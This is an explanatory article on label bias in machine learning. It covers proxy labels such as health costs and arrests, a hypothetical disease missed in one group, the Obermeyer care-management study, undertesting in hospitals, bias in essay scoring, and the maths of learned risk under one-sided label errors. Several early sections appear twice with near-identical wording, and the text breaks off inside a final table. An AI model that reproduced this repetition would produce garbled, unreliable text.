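# When training labels record one group's version of the truth

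## What does it mean for a label to record one group's version of the truth?

Developers usually use supervised machine learning to build systems that diagnose, grade or sort. They gather examples and attach an answer, called a label, to each. A chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumonia", a loan application "repaid" and an online comment "toxic". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. Developers then test the model on labelled examples that they held back. Both steps compare the outputs with the labels rather than with the world, so training pushes the model to reproduce any mistake that runs through the labels.

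The target is what a label should record, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Often nobody can observe it. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, point out that physicians care about a patient's risk of heart disease and moderators care about whether a comment is toxic, but datasets hold only test results and people's ratings. A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in place of a hidden target, as when the cost of care stands in for medical need or re-arrest stands in for reoffending.

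Ground truth means the labels a project treats as correct when it trains or tests a model. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the "assumed correct labels", and the assumption can be wrong. Researchers who experiment on faulty labels therefore need labels to compare them with. They call these clean labels, meaning labels that they know, or are willing to assume, match the target.

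A group is any set of people who share a characteristic such as sex, age, race, language or hospital. It may consist of the people whom the examples describe, such as patients, or of the raters (also called annotators) who supply the labels. Label bias is a systematic difference between label and target whose size or direction depends on the group. For a yes-or-no label, two probabilities capture it:

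$$m_g = \Pr(\text{label = no} \mid \text{target = yes, group } g)$$

$$w_g = \Pr(\text{label = yes} \mid \text{target = no, group } g)$$

Labels are biased if their false negative rate or false positive rate differs between groups. Each rate is calculated among people with the same true status, so a difference in how common a disease is doesn't count as bias. Suppose doctors miss one case in ten in every group, but the disease is twice as common in one group. A larger share of that group is wrongly labeled healthy, even though the doctors are equally good at spotting the disease in both groups.

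### A disease with two signs

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people, A and B, each include 100 people with a disease. The official rule for diagnosis requires a certain sign on a scan. The researchers who wrote the rule had studied mostly patients from A, and the sign appears in 90 of A's patients but only 50 of B's. The remaining patients have a different sign, which the rule does not mention. No healthy person has the official sign, and the doctors apply the rule without error.

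| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Official sign, label "disease" | 90 | 50 |
| Other sign only, label "no disease" | 10 | 50 |
| Model's accuracy against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Share of real cases the model finds | 90% | 50% |

The model in the table reproduces the labels perfectly, even for new patients. Its true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) is 90% in group A and 50% in group B. Its false positive rate (the share of non-cases it flags) is zero in both. But an evaluator who has only the labels will compute a true positive rate of 100% for each group, because the 60 missed patients are labeled healthy.

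Checking calibration doesn't reveal this problem either. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that about one in five of the people it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Here the average predicted risk would be 9% in A and 5% in B, matching the labels exactly, although the true rate is 10% in both. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which, as the bias in one group's labels grew, the predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label but drifted further from the true one.

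For such cases, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that other researchers had applied to child-welfare screening. It involves imagining a model that predicts the label with perfect accuracy and asking what concerns remain. For the two-sign disease, such a model would still leave 60 patients undiagnosed, 50 of them in B.

### A wrong record, a borrowed yardstick, or no single fact

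Sometimes a fact exists, but the record of it is wrong more often for one group. For example, whether a person reoffended is a fact, but the data show only arrests, which also depend on where the police look. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses this case as its running example, with reoffending as the true label and re-arrest as the proxy. Better records would in principle solve the problem.

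Better record-keeping would not fix the labels for the two-sign disease, because every doctor followed the rule and a second doctor would confirm every label. The problem is that the rule was based on one group's patients. Discovering this requires evidence from outside the rule, such as what later happens to the patients labeled "no disease". Researchers suspect that a scale for grading knee arthritis has the same problem.

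For a label like "toxic", there may be no single correct answer. Raters from different groups can disagree about a comment without any of them making a mistake, and a label that records the majority's reading is then accurate for the majority. Whether that amounts to label bias depends on whose judgement the label ought to record. I don't think any measurement can settle that, so somebody has to decide it.

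## What does it mean for a label to record one group's version of the truth?

Supervised machine learning is the usual way of building a system that diagnoses, grades or sorts. Developers gather examples, such as chest X-rays, loan applications or online comments, and give each one an answer, called a label, such as "pneumonia", "repaid" or "toxic". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. Developers then test the model on labelled examples that they held back. Both training and testing compare the model's outputs with the labels rather than with the world, so a consistent mistake in the labels becomes part of what the model has to reproduce.

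The target is what a label should record, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Often nobody can observe the target. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that physicians care about a patient's risk of heart disease and moderators care about whether a comment is toxic, but datasets hold only test results and people's ratings. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for a hidden target, such as the cost of care for medical need or re-arrest for reoffending.

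Ground truth means the labels a project treats as correct when it trains or tests a model. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the "assumed correct labels", and the assumption can be wrong. Researchers who run experiments on faulty labels therefore compare them with clean labels, which they know, or are willing to assume, match the target.

A group is any set of people who share a characteristic such as sex, age, race, language or hospital. It may consist of the people whom the examples describe, such as patients, or of the raters (also called annotators) who supply the labels. Label bias is a systematic difference between label and target whose size or direction depends on the group. For a yes-or-no label, two probabilities capture it:

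$$m_g = \Pr(\text{label = no} \mid \text{target = yes, group } g)$$

$$w_g = \Pr(\text{label = yes} \mid \text{target = no, group } g)$$

Labels are biased if the rate of missed cases or the rate of false positives differs between groups. Each rate is calculated among people with the same true condition, because the overall share of wrong labels also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose doctors miss one case in ten in both groups, but one group has twice as much disease. A larger share of that group will be wrongly labelled healthy, even though the doctors are equally good at spotting the disease in both groups.

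### A disease with two signs

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The official rule for diagnosis requires a certain sign on a scan. The researchers who wrote the rule had studied mostly patients from A, and the sign appears in 90 of A's patients but only 50 of B's. The other 10 patients in A and 50 in B have a different sign, which the rule does not mention. No healthy person has the official sign, and the doctors always apply the rule correctly.

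| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Official sign, label "disease" | 90 | 50 |
| Other sign only, label "no disease" | 10 | 50 |
| Model's accuracy against the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Share of real cases the model finds | 90% | 50% |

The model in the table predicts the labels perfectly, even for new patients. Its true positive rate, the share of real cases it flags, is 90% in A and 50% in B. Its false positive rate, the share of non-cases it flags, is zero in both. But an evaluator who has only the labels will compute a true positive rate of 100% for each group, because the 60 missed patients are labeled healthy.

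Checking calibration would not reveal the problem either. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that about one in five of the people it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Here the average predicted risk would be 9% in A and 5% in B, exactly matching the labels, although the true rate is 10% in both. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), as the bias in the label grew, the predictor stayed calibrated against the biased label but its predictions moved further from the true one.

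Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment for such cases called the Oracle Test, which earlier researchers had applied to child-welfare screening. It involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and considering what concerns remain. In the two-sign disease example, such a model would still leave 60 patients undiagnosed, 50 of them in B.

### A wrong record, a borrowed yardstick, or no single fact

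Sometimes a fact exists, but the record of it is wrong more often for one group than for others. A person either did or did not commit another offence, but the data include only arrests, which also depend on where the police look. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) examines this case, treating reoffending as the true label and re-arrest as the proxy. Better records would in principle solve the problem.

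The rule for diagnosing the two-sign disease came from one group's patients, so better record-keeping would not fix the labels. Every doctor followed the rule, and a second doctor would confirm every label. Detecting the problem requires evidence from outside the rule, such as how patients labeled "no disease" fare later. Researchers have suggested that a scale for grading knee arthritis may have the same problem.

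A label like "toxic" may have no single correct answer. Raters from different groups can disagree about a comment without any of them being mistaken, and a label that records the majority's judgement is accurate for the majority. Whether that is label bias depends on whose judgement the label should record, and someone has to decide that before anyone can measure the bias.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a notation that helps here. They treat labelling as a measurement. If item $j$ has one true label $\mu_j$, the label that rater $i$ gives it on occasion $t$ is

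$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\beta_j$ is error due to the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is a passing slip from tiredness or distraction. In one of their illustrations, raters check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures. A rater with medical knowledge marks it true every time and a rater without it marks it false every time, which is $\rho$. A rater who accepts on one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth, and rejects it on another, shows $\sigma$.

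Many projects collect several ratings per item and keep the most common answer. This majority vote tends to cancel $\sigma$, but it cannot cancel a tendency that most of the raters share or a difficulty that is greater for items about one group, and label bias can enter through both. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues replace the single $\mu_j$ with a true label that varies from rater to rater. They also provide a diagnostic for judging whether a single or a varying true label suits a dataset better.

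### Noise and missing data

Random label noise consists of mistakes that do not depend on the group and have no pattern, like typing errors. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) separates it from label bias in a small model of loan decisions. One probability sets how often applicants from the disadvantaged group unfairly get a negative label, and another, the same for everybody, sets how often a label is flipped by accident. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* suggests that social scientists have paid label bias little attention because they often assume that proxies differ from true labels only by random noise. Their causal estimates can still be valid under that assumption, but existing research contradicts it when arrests are used as a proxy for offending.

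An error can be systematic without favouring any group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses the scoring of applicants and writes $B$ for the distortion in the label. The advantage that the labels give men over women is $E[B \mid \text{men}] - E[B \mid \text{women}]$. If graders mark everyone down by half a point, this difference is zero. The analysis also includes a separate term for bias that the algorithm would show even with correct labels, so a gap between groups does not prove that the labels caused it.

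A group is under-represented when the training data has too few examples from it, even if all their labels are correct. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared this problem with label bias by introducing each into training data and leaving the test data unchanged. On a collection of chest X-rays, the true positive rates for men and women differed by 0.01 before any changes. Removing all the women's X-rays from the training data raised the gap to 0.06. Keeping them but switching 20% of their positive labels to negative raised it to 0.09, and switching all of their positive labels raised it to 0.48.

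The result does not hold for every dataset. On Compas (criminal justice records) and Folktables (employment records), switching every positive label in the disadvantaged group made no significant difference to the gap. Those two datasets have the lowest separability of the eight dataset-and-group pairings in the study. Separability is how well a model can tell from the input which group an example belongs to. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found that it varies widely. For example, they found that a model can tell a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray but only poorly from a photograph of the retina. The comparison is also limited because the test sets, which Ceccon and colleagues call unbiased, are random samples of the original data, so any label bias already in the X-ray collection is also in the test set.

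### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

Groups can also differ in reality, and a good model of disease should reflect that. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort the possibilities by cause. In their scheme a disease produces visible signs $X_Z$ in a medical image, while group membership leaves other traces $X_A$, such as skin colour or the artefacts of a local scanner. A dataset is free of bias, in their sense, if the traces add nothing to the prediction of the label $Y$ once the signs are known:

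$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

This condition can fail if group membership affects who gets the disease, what signs they show, or how they are labelled. It can also fail if the data are collected selectively. Each kind of disparity can be fair or unfair, and a rough test is whether you would expect the causal path to persist in an unbiased setting where the model is used.

| Disparity | What varies with the group | Fair example | Unfair example |
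|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts the rates |
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages |
| Annotation | The criteria or quality of the labelling | Doctors weigh age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels reports less well in some languages |

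*CIPHER* (2026) gives another example of a difference in presentation: a collapsed lung looks different in a smaller chest.

The two annotation examples show that unequal treatment by the labeller is not always an error. Osteoporosis and the diseases that resemble it vary in frequency with age, so two patients of different ages with the same features on a CT scan may correctly receive different diagnoses. It is then useful for a model to pick up signs of age from the scan, provided that the hospitals using it diagnose in the same way. In the unfair example, a language model converts radiology reports into labels for the scans. It was trained on more English than Spanish, so it mislabels patients with Spanish reports more often. An image classifier trained on these labels can associate a particular place's scanner artefacts with that place's faulty labels.

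The data alone are not enough to distinguish the fair member of each pair from the unfair one. Jones and colleagues conclude that every method of measuring or correcting bias rests on causal and ethical assumptions, and Jones and Glocker repeat this conclusion in their primer. The two-sign disease supports their conclusion, because its labels show a rate of 9% in A and 5% in B, which looks just like a real difference in prevalence.

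The example also shows a limit of the scheme. The label depends only on the official sign, so knowing a patient's group adds nothing to the prediction, and the dataset meets the condition for being free of bias even though it misses half of B's patients. *No Fair Lunch* assumes in its main examples that the label derives from the disease itself, whereas here it derives from one of the signs. Jones and colleagues suggest correcting unfair annotation by relabelling the data under a consistent policy, but the policy here was already consistent.

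### Ground truth as a product of choices

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that people construct every ground truth by choosing what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them. One research team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When the team regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes, a new model reached 92%. The right ground truth depends on what the people planning a rover landing need to distinguish. In a widely used mushroom dataset, the compiler put species of unknown edibility into the "poisonous" class, and nobody can now tell from the data which species those were.

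Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that experts are neutral instruments by pointing out that radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. They concede that more data may improve a model, but note that somebody still has to choose how to collect and label it. They accept that documenting these choices takes work, but consider it necessary. Munir and colleagues reach a similar view from a review of 346 papers on annotation. They describe ground truth as something people manufacture through choices that often go unseen.

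The examples support a narrower claim than the position paper's title. The merged class can be called misleading because whether a mushroom is poisonous does not depend on anyone's choice. Labelling choices produce label bias when the resulting errors fall more heavily on one group, so a coarser map of Mars is not an example, since it puts no group of people at a disadvantage. The argument is strongest when the label is itself a judgement, because the choice of raters can then determine the answer.

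Chatbot training relies on such judgements. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Their recorded choices are called preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on this data to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones, then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and uses the preference data to make the language model more likely to produce the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one. Both methods use the rater's choice as a label, and the goal of producing a better answer does not specify who should find it better.

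*Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2026) objects that preference datasets routinely reduce several people's choices to one label. That label also depends on whose choices are collected. Högberg and colleagues cite researchers who trained a version of the language model GPT-3 on the preferences of 40 contractors and warned that the contractors were "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use the model.

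## How do labels come to fit one group better than another?

A label can depend on who supplies it, as with the 40 contractors, and a diagnostic scale drawn from one population can leave out signs that are common in another. Ordinary record-keeping can also make labels fit one group better. A developer needs a label for every training example, and the cheapest source is usually a record that a billing office, a laboratory or an examiner has already made for another purpose.

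### Health spending as a label for health need

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, all insured.

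The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines, age and sex but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and anaemia than white patients with the same scores, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

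The algorithm was good at predicting costs. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so it was roughly calibrated for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore tends to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill white patient, so a Black patient has to be sicker to reach the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

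Comparing average spending would not have revealed this. Black patients in the sample had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 versus $7,540) because they had more illnesses.

To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They then looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
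|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share of the group that would qualify. The larger increase in the abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that used the original algorithm's scores. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The 46.5% figure indicates how far the original selection was from treating equally ill patients equally, and no retrained model reached that share.

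Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

There is a reasonable case for the cost label, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and the industry commonly judged such algorithms by how well they predicted costs. But I think the case is considerably weaker because even a buyer who cared only about savings would have had a reason to choose avoidable costs instead. The programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other spending, such as on primary care. As the table shows, switching the label to avoidable costs is enough to raise the Black share to 21.0%.

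The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that New York's regulators told Optum, the company responsible for the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study.

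Federal rules now cover such software, but they focus on its inputs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This duty would probably cover the cost algorithm because it used age and sex. It would not cover a tool with the same label and none of those inputs, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply. Organisations had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that changes at the federal health department had made its enforcement plans less clear.

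Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, also uses spending as a label. It bases its payments to private insurers on risk scores estimated from past spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* warns that this spending reflects long-standing disparities in access to care.

### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Many medical labels depend on whether a doctor ordered a test. Sepsis models, for example, often use definitions based on laboratory results, so a patient who wasn't tested counts as not having sepsis. Developers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else.

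Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analyse what happens when testing differs between groups. "Disparate censorship" is a difference in overall testing rates between groups, so called because an untested patient's true condition is hidden, or censored. Undertesting means that patients in one group are less likely to be tested than patients with the same risk in another group.

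Recorded labels can differ from the truth. Suppose three hospitals each see 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, with 100 infected patients in each group. The test is always right, and the hospitals record untested patients as uninfected.

| | Tests in A | Tests in B | Label "infected" in A | Label "infected" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 400 | 300 | 90 | 60 |
| Hospital 2 | 400 | 300 | 90 | 90 |
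| Hospital 3 | 300 | 300 | 90 | 60 |

At Hospital 1, the labels miss 10% of infections in group A and 40% in group B. Hospital 2 has the same testing rates but no label bias, because the extra tests in A all went to uninfected people. Hospital 3 tests equal numbers from each group but still misses four times as many infections in B, which could happen if its doctors look for signs that are more typical of A.

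Chang and colleagues then worked out when undertesting makes a model perform worse for one group. They measured how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, within each group and between groups. If the groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, undertesting creates no gap, because the model cannot distinguish the groups and any harm from the missing cases affects both.

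If the groups differ in their characteristics, a gap can appear when doctors undertest the higher-risk group. Undertesting the lower-risk group has much less effect, because that group has fewer cases to miss. In simulations of this second case, the groups' ranking scores, which run from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.01, even when the labels missed nearly all of the lower-risk group's cases.

The same characteristics can also mean different risks in different groups. Heart attacks, for instance, may present differently in women and men. The result then depends on how doctors decide whom to test. If they weigh the signs correctly for each group but set too high a risk threshold for testing one group, the patients at highest risk still get tested, and a model that knows each patient's group can learn to rank patients correctly by risk. If doctors rely on signs that matter less in one group,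 they also miss high-risk patients in that group, and the gap between groups grows as the mismatch between those signs and the group's actual risk increases.

These results assume that a patient's characteristics fully determine whether they have the disease, which is rarely true. They also apply only to how a model ranks patients. A model could rank B's patients perfectly and still underestimate their risk, because Hospital 1's labels show an infection rate of 6% in B when the true rate is 10%.

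In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) examined common tests in MIMIC-IV, a widely used dataset from a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely than white patients to get most of the tests. Because those figures did not account for how ill the patients were, Chang and colleagues matched Black and white emergency patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, at the Boston hospital and at one in Michigan.

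In Boston, matching cut the gap in complete blood counts from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, and in Michigan the gap after matching was 2.0 points. Blood cultures matter more here because sepsis definitions use them, and their Boston rates were 10.3% for white patients and 9.5% for Black patients. For troponin, a marker of heart damage, the rate was lower for white patients (17.2%) than for Black patients (19.3%).

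The matching variables explain most of the raw difference in blood counts in Boston. The remaining differences could come from undertesting one group or overtesting the other. The researchers could not tell which, because the records contain no diagnosis for an infection that nobody tested for. The testing gaps are well documented, but how much label bias they cause is unknown.

Treatment decisions can distort labels in the same way. Drukker, Chen and colleagues, in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, describe a model that predicts admission to intensive care. If a hospital's admissions are biased, the labels are too, and the model learns to repeat the bias. In the matched Boston visits, the hospital admitted 37.7% of white patients and 35.0% of Black patients to its wards, though this difference alone does not prove bias.

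### Essay marks

Developers usually train essay-scoring software on marks from human readers. Let $T$ be the skill an exam is meant to measure, $H$ the human mark and $M$ the machine's mark, all on the same scale. If $\Delta$ stands for the difference between two groups' averages, then

$$\Delta M = \Delta T + \Delta(H - T) + \Delta(M - H)$$

The first term on the right is a real difference in skill. The second is label bias, which can come from the markers or from the rubric, the rules they mark by. The third is whatever the machine adds. Researchers can calculate the third term from the two sets of marks, but they cannot separate the first two without other evidence about skill.

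Most studies of fairness in essay scoring have looked at the third term. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared human and machine marks by gender, ethnicity and country for ETS, which runs the TOEFL test of English and the GRE test for graduate school. On an older version of the GRE, ETS's scoring program differed notably from human markers on essays from some demographic groups. These differences did not harm candidates' scores because ETS used the program only to check the human mark.

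Studies of language models still mostly use human marks as the standard. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity*, trained XLNet, a language model, on marked student essays. They measured its accuracy by its agreement with the human marks, then compared its scores by gender, ethnicity and whether students were still learning English. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, looked at written answers to school science questions and checked whether the gap between English learners and other students was the same in machine marks as in human marks. They found no machine bias and no distortion of the human gap when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 English learners, but saw possible problems when it included only about 200.

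That is good evidence that a small sample of learners can cause trouble, but it doesn't show that the human marks were fair. If markers had confused weak English with weak science, a model with plenty of data would have reproduced that mistake, and the result would have counted as unbiased in the study.

Scoring differences between groups can also arise without training on marked essays. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examined a language model that scored essays from written instructions. When the model correctly guessed a student's first-language background, its marks differed more from human marks for non-native writers than for native writers. When it guessed wrongly, the pattern reversed.

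*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent comparison by first language. Gayed fine-tuned an open model, Gemma-3-27B, on 480 essays and used it to mark 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages. The model's marks fell into the same band (low, medium or high) as the human marks 77.79% of the time. Within each band assigned by human markers, the model gave higher marks to writers with European first languages than to writers with East Asian ones. Gayed rules out the mix of essays used for fine-tuning as the cause.

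The model may be biased against East Asian writers, but an accurate model could produce the same pattern. The three bands are coarse, and European-language essays may tend to fall near the top of each band and East Asian ones near the bottom. The human markers may also have been more generous to East Asian writers. Harsher marking of East Asian writers would tend to have the opposite effect, because they would need better essays to reach the same band.

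Other data could help to separate these explanations:

- **The writing.** Finer human marks would show whether the essays within a band are really of equal quality. Other measures of the same students' English, such as speaking tests or later grades in courses taught in English, would help to show whether the groups differ in skill.
- **The markers.** Researchers could give the same essay to several markers and vary what they are told about the writer. Hiding the writer's identity may not be enough, because the essay itself can contain clues to the writer's first language.
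- **The rubric.** Editors could correct unidiomatic phrasing while leaving the argument alone, and markers could then score both versions. If the mark rises, the rubric or the way markers apply it rewards idiom, and the examiners have to decide whether idiom is part of the skill they mean to test.

Agreement between markers would not settle the matter, any more than a second doctor's opinion would for the two-sign disease.

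### Why the dataset does not reveal the error

In each of these cases, the error is in the label before training begins, and the label looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A $5,000 bill does not show how much care the patient needed but did not get. Hospital records usually show who had a test, but the label loses that information once a developer counts missing results as negative.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost label by comparing the algorithm's scores with diagnoses and laboratory results from patients' health records. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that the developer and the health system should have made this comparison before deploying the algorithm. The equivalent check for undertesting would be to test a random sample of the patients doctors had chosen not to test. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*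 (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics reviewers should ask researchers to justify their labels as well as their models' performance.

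## What does a model learn from labels that are wrong for one group?

A model that predicts disease usually outputs a probability. Under standard training objectives, the best probability for a set of similar patients is the share of them with a positive label. If doctors miss more cases in one group, that share will be too low for the group, and so will the model's predictions.

### The learned risk

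Take patients from one group who have the same recorded features, and let $r$ be their true risk, the share of them who have the disease. Let $m$ be the share of real cases that the group's labels miss, and $f$ the share of non-cases with a false positive label (the earlier $m_g$ and $w_g$). Sick patients with a correct label make up $(1-m)r$ of the total, and healthy patients with a wrong one make up $f(1-r)$. The learned risk, meaning the best fit to the labels, is the sum:

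$$q = (1-m)\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Suppose the labels miss 40% of the group's cases and contain no false positives. Of 100 patients with a true risk of 0.7, 70 are sick, but only 42 have a positive label, so the model learns a risk of 0.42. A hospital that flags everyone above 0.5 will flag none of them. To be flagged, a patient in this group needs a true risk above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor guide to how many patients the model will miss. The model would flag nobody if every patient in the group had a true risk of 0.7, but it would flag everybody if they all had a true risk of 0.9, which it would learn as 0.54. If the labels missed half or more of the cases, even a patient who was certain to have the disease would stay below the cut-off.

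False positive labels have the opposite effect. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which 70% of one group's negative labels have flipped to positive. A model fitted to that group learns a risk of 0.7 for people whose true risk is zero, and flags the whole group.

Within a group, the learned risk still rises with the true risk as long as $m + f$ is less than 1, so the model ranks the group's patients correctly, but it can misrank patients from different groups. With $m = 0.4$ and $f = 0$, a patient with a true risk of 0.8 gets a score of 0.48 and ranks below a patient with a true risk of 0.5 from a correctly labelled group. This matters for any system that gives scarce places to the highest scores, as the care-management programmes did.

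The calculation assumes that labelling errors depend only on the target and the group. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that, in practice, people mislabel difficult or ambiguous examples more often than easy ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the formula still holds if each patient has their own $m$ and $f$. It also proves that, under some further conditions, the ranking stays the same if errors are most common in borderline cases. The two-sign disease does not meet those conditions, because all of the missed cases have the unofficial sign. The model learns a risk of zero for those cases and the correct risk for patients with the official sign.

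### Errors in both directions

Now suppose the labels miss 20% of the group's cases and wrongly mark 20% of its non-cases as positive. The learned risk is $0.2 + 0.6r$, so a true risk of 0.7 becomes 0.62 and a true risk of 0.3 becomes 0.38. The two kinds of error cancel at a true risk of 0.5, so a cut-off there flags the same patients as correct labels would. Symmetric noise therefore does less harm than one-sided errors. Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*: unequal error rates bias what a model learns, while equal rates below one half do not, under mild conditions.

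Menon and colleagues prove that the protection applies only to a cut-off of 0.5. Screening programmes may prefer a lower cut-off because a missed disease is worse than an unnecessary follow-up. In this example, a cut-off of 0.2 would flag every patient in the group with a true risk above zero, and a cut-off of 0.8 would flag nobody. Symmetric errors in one group's labels can therefore lead to very unequal treatment.

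The result also depends on the model being flexible enough to fit the learned risk. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that some common methods of training linear models can produce classifiers no better than guessing, even with symmetric noise.

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, compared the effects of random and consistent errors. They trained networks to outline tumours in brain scans after distorting the outlines in the training data, then measured how well the networks' outlines overlapped with the original ones. Small random distortions made no measurable difference, and unrealistically large ones reduced the overlap score by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline five pixels in the same direction reduced the score by about 10%.

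Another of their tests suggests that networks don't always reproduce a consistent error in full. When the researchers removed the left half of every tumour from the training outlines, the score fell by only 5% to 8%. A network that copied the half-outlines exactly would have scored about a third lower than one that drew whole tumours. This may be because the two halves of a tumour look alike, which makes it hard for the network to learn where the labels are wrong.

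### When the model cannot tell the groups apart

The same difficulty arises with groups of people. The calculations so far assume that the model can tell which group a patient belongs to, either from a recorded field or from clues in the data. If it can't, its prediction is an average over the groups the patient might belong to:

$$q(x) = \sum_g \Pr(g \mid x)\; q_g(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, such as an image, and $q_g(x)$ is the risk that the labels imply for input $x$ in group $g$. Jones and Glocker point out that separability enters the formula as $\Pr(g \mid x)$. When the image contains no clue to the group, this probability is the group's share of the data.

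Suppose again that the labels miss 40% of one group's cases and contain no false positives, and that a given image carries the same true risk $r$ in every group. If the affected group makes up 20% of patients and the model cannot identify it, the learned risk is $0.8r + 0.2 \times 0.6r = 0.92r$. Every patient's predicted risk is 8% too low, even in groups with perfect labels.

| Labels | Learned risk when the true risk is 0.7 | True risk needed to pass a cut-off of 0.5 |
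|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.50 |
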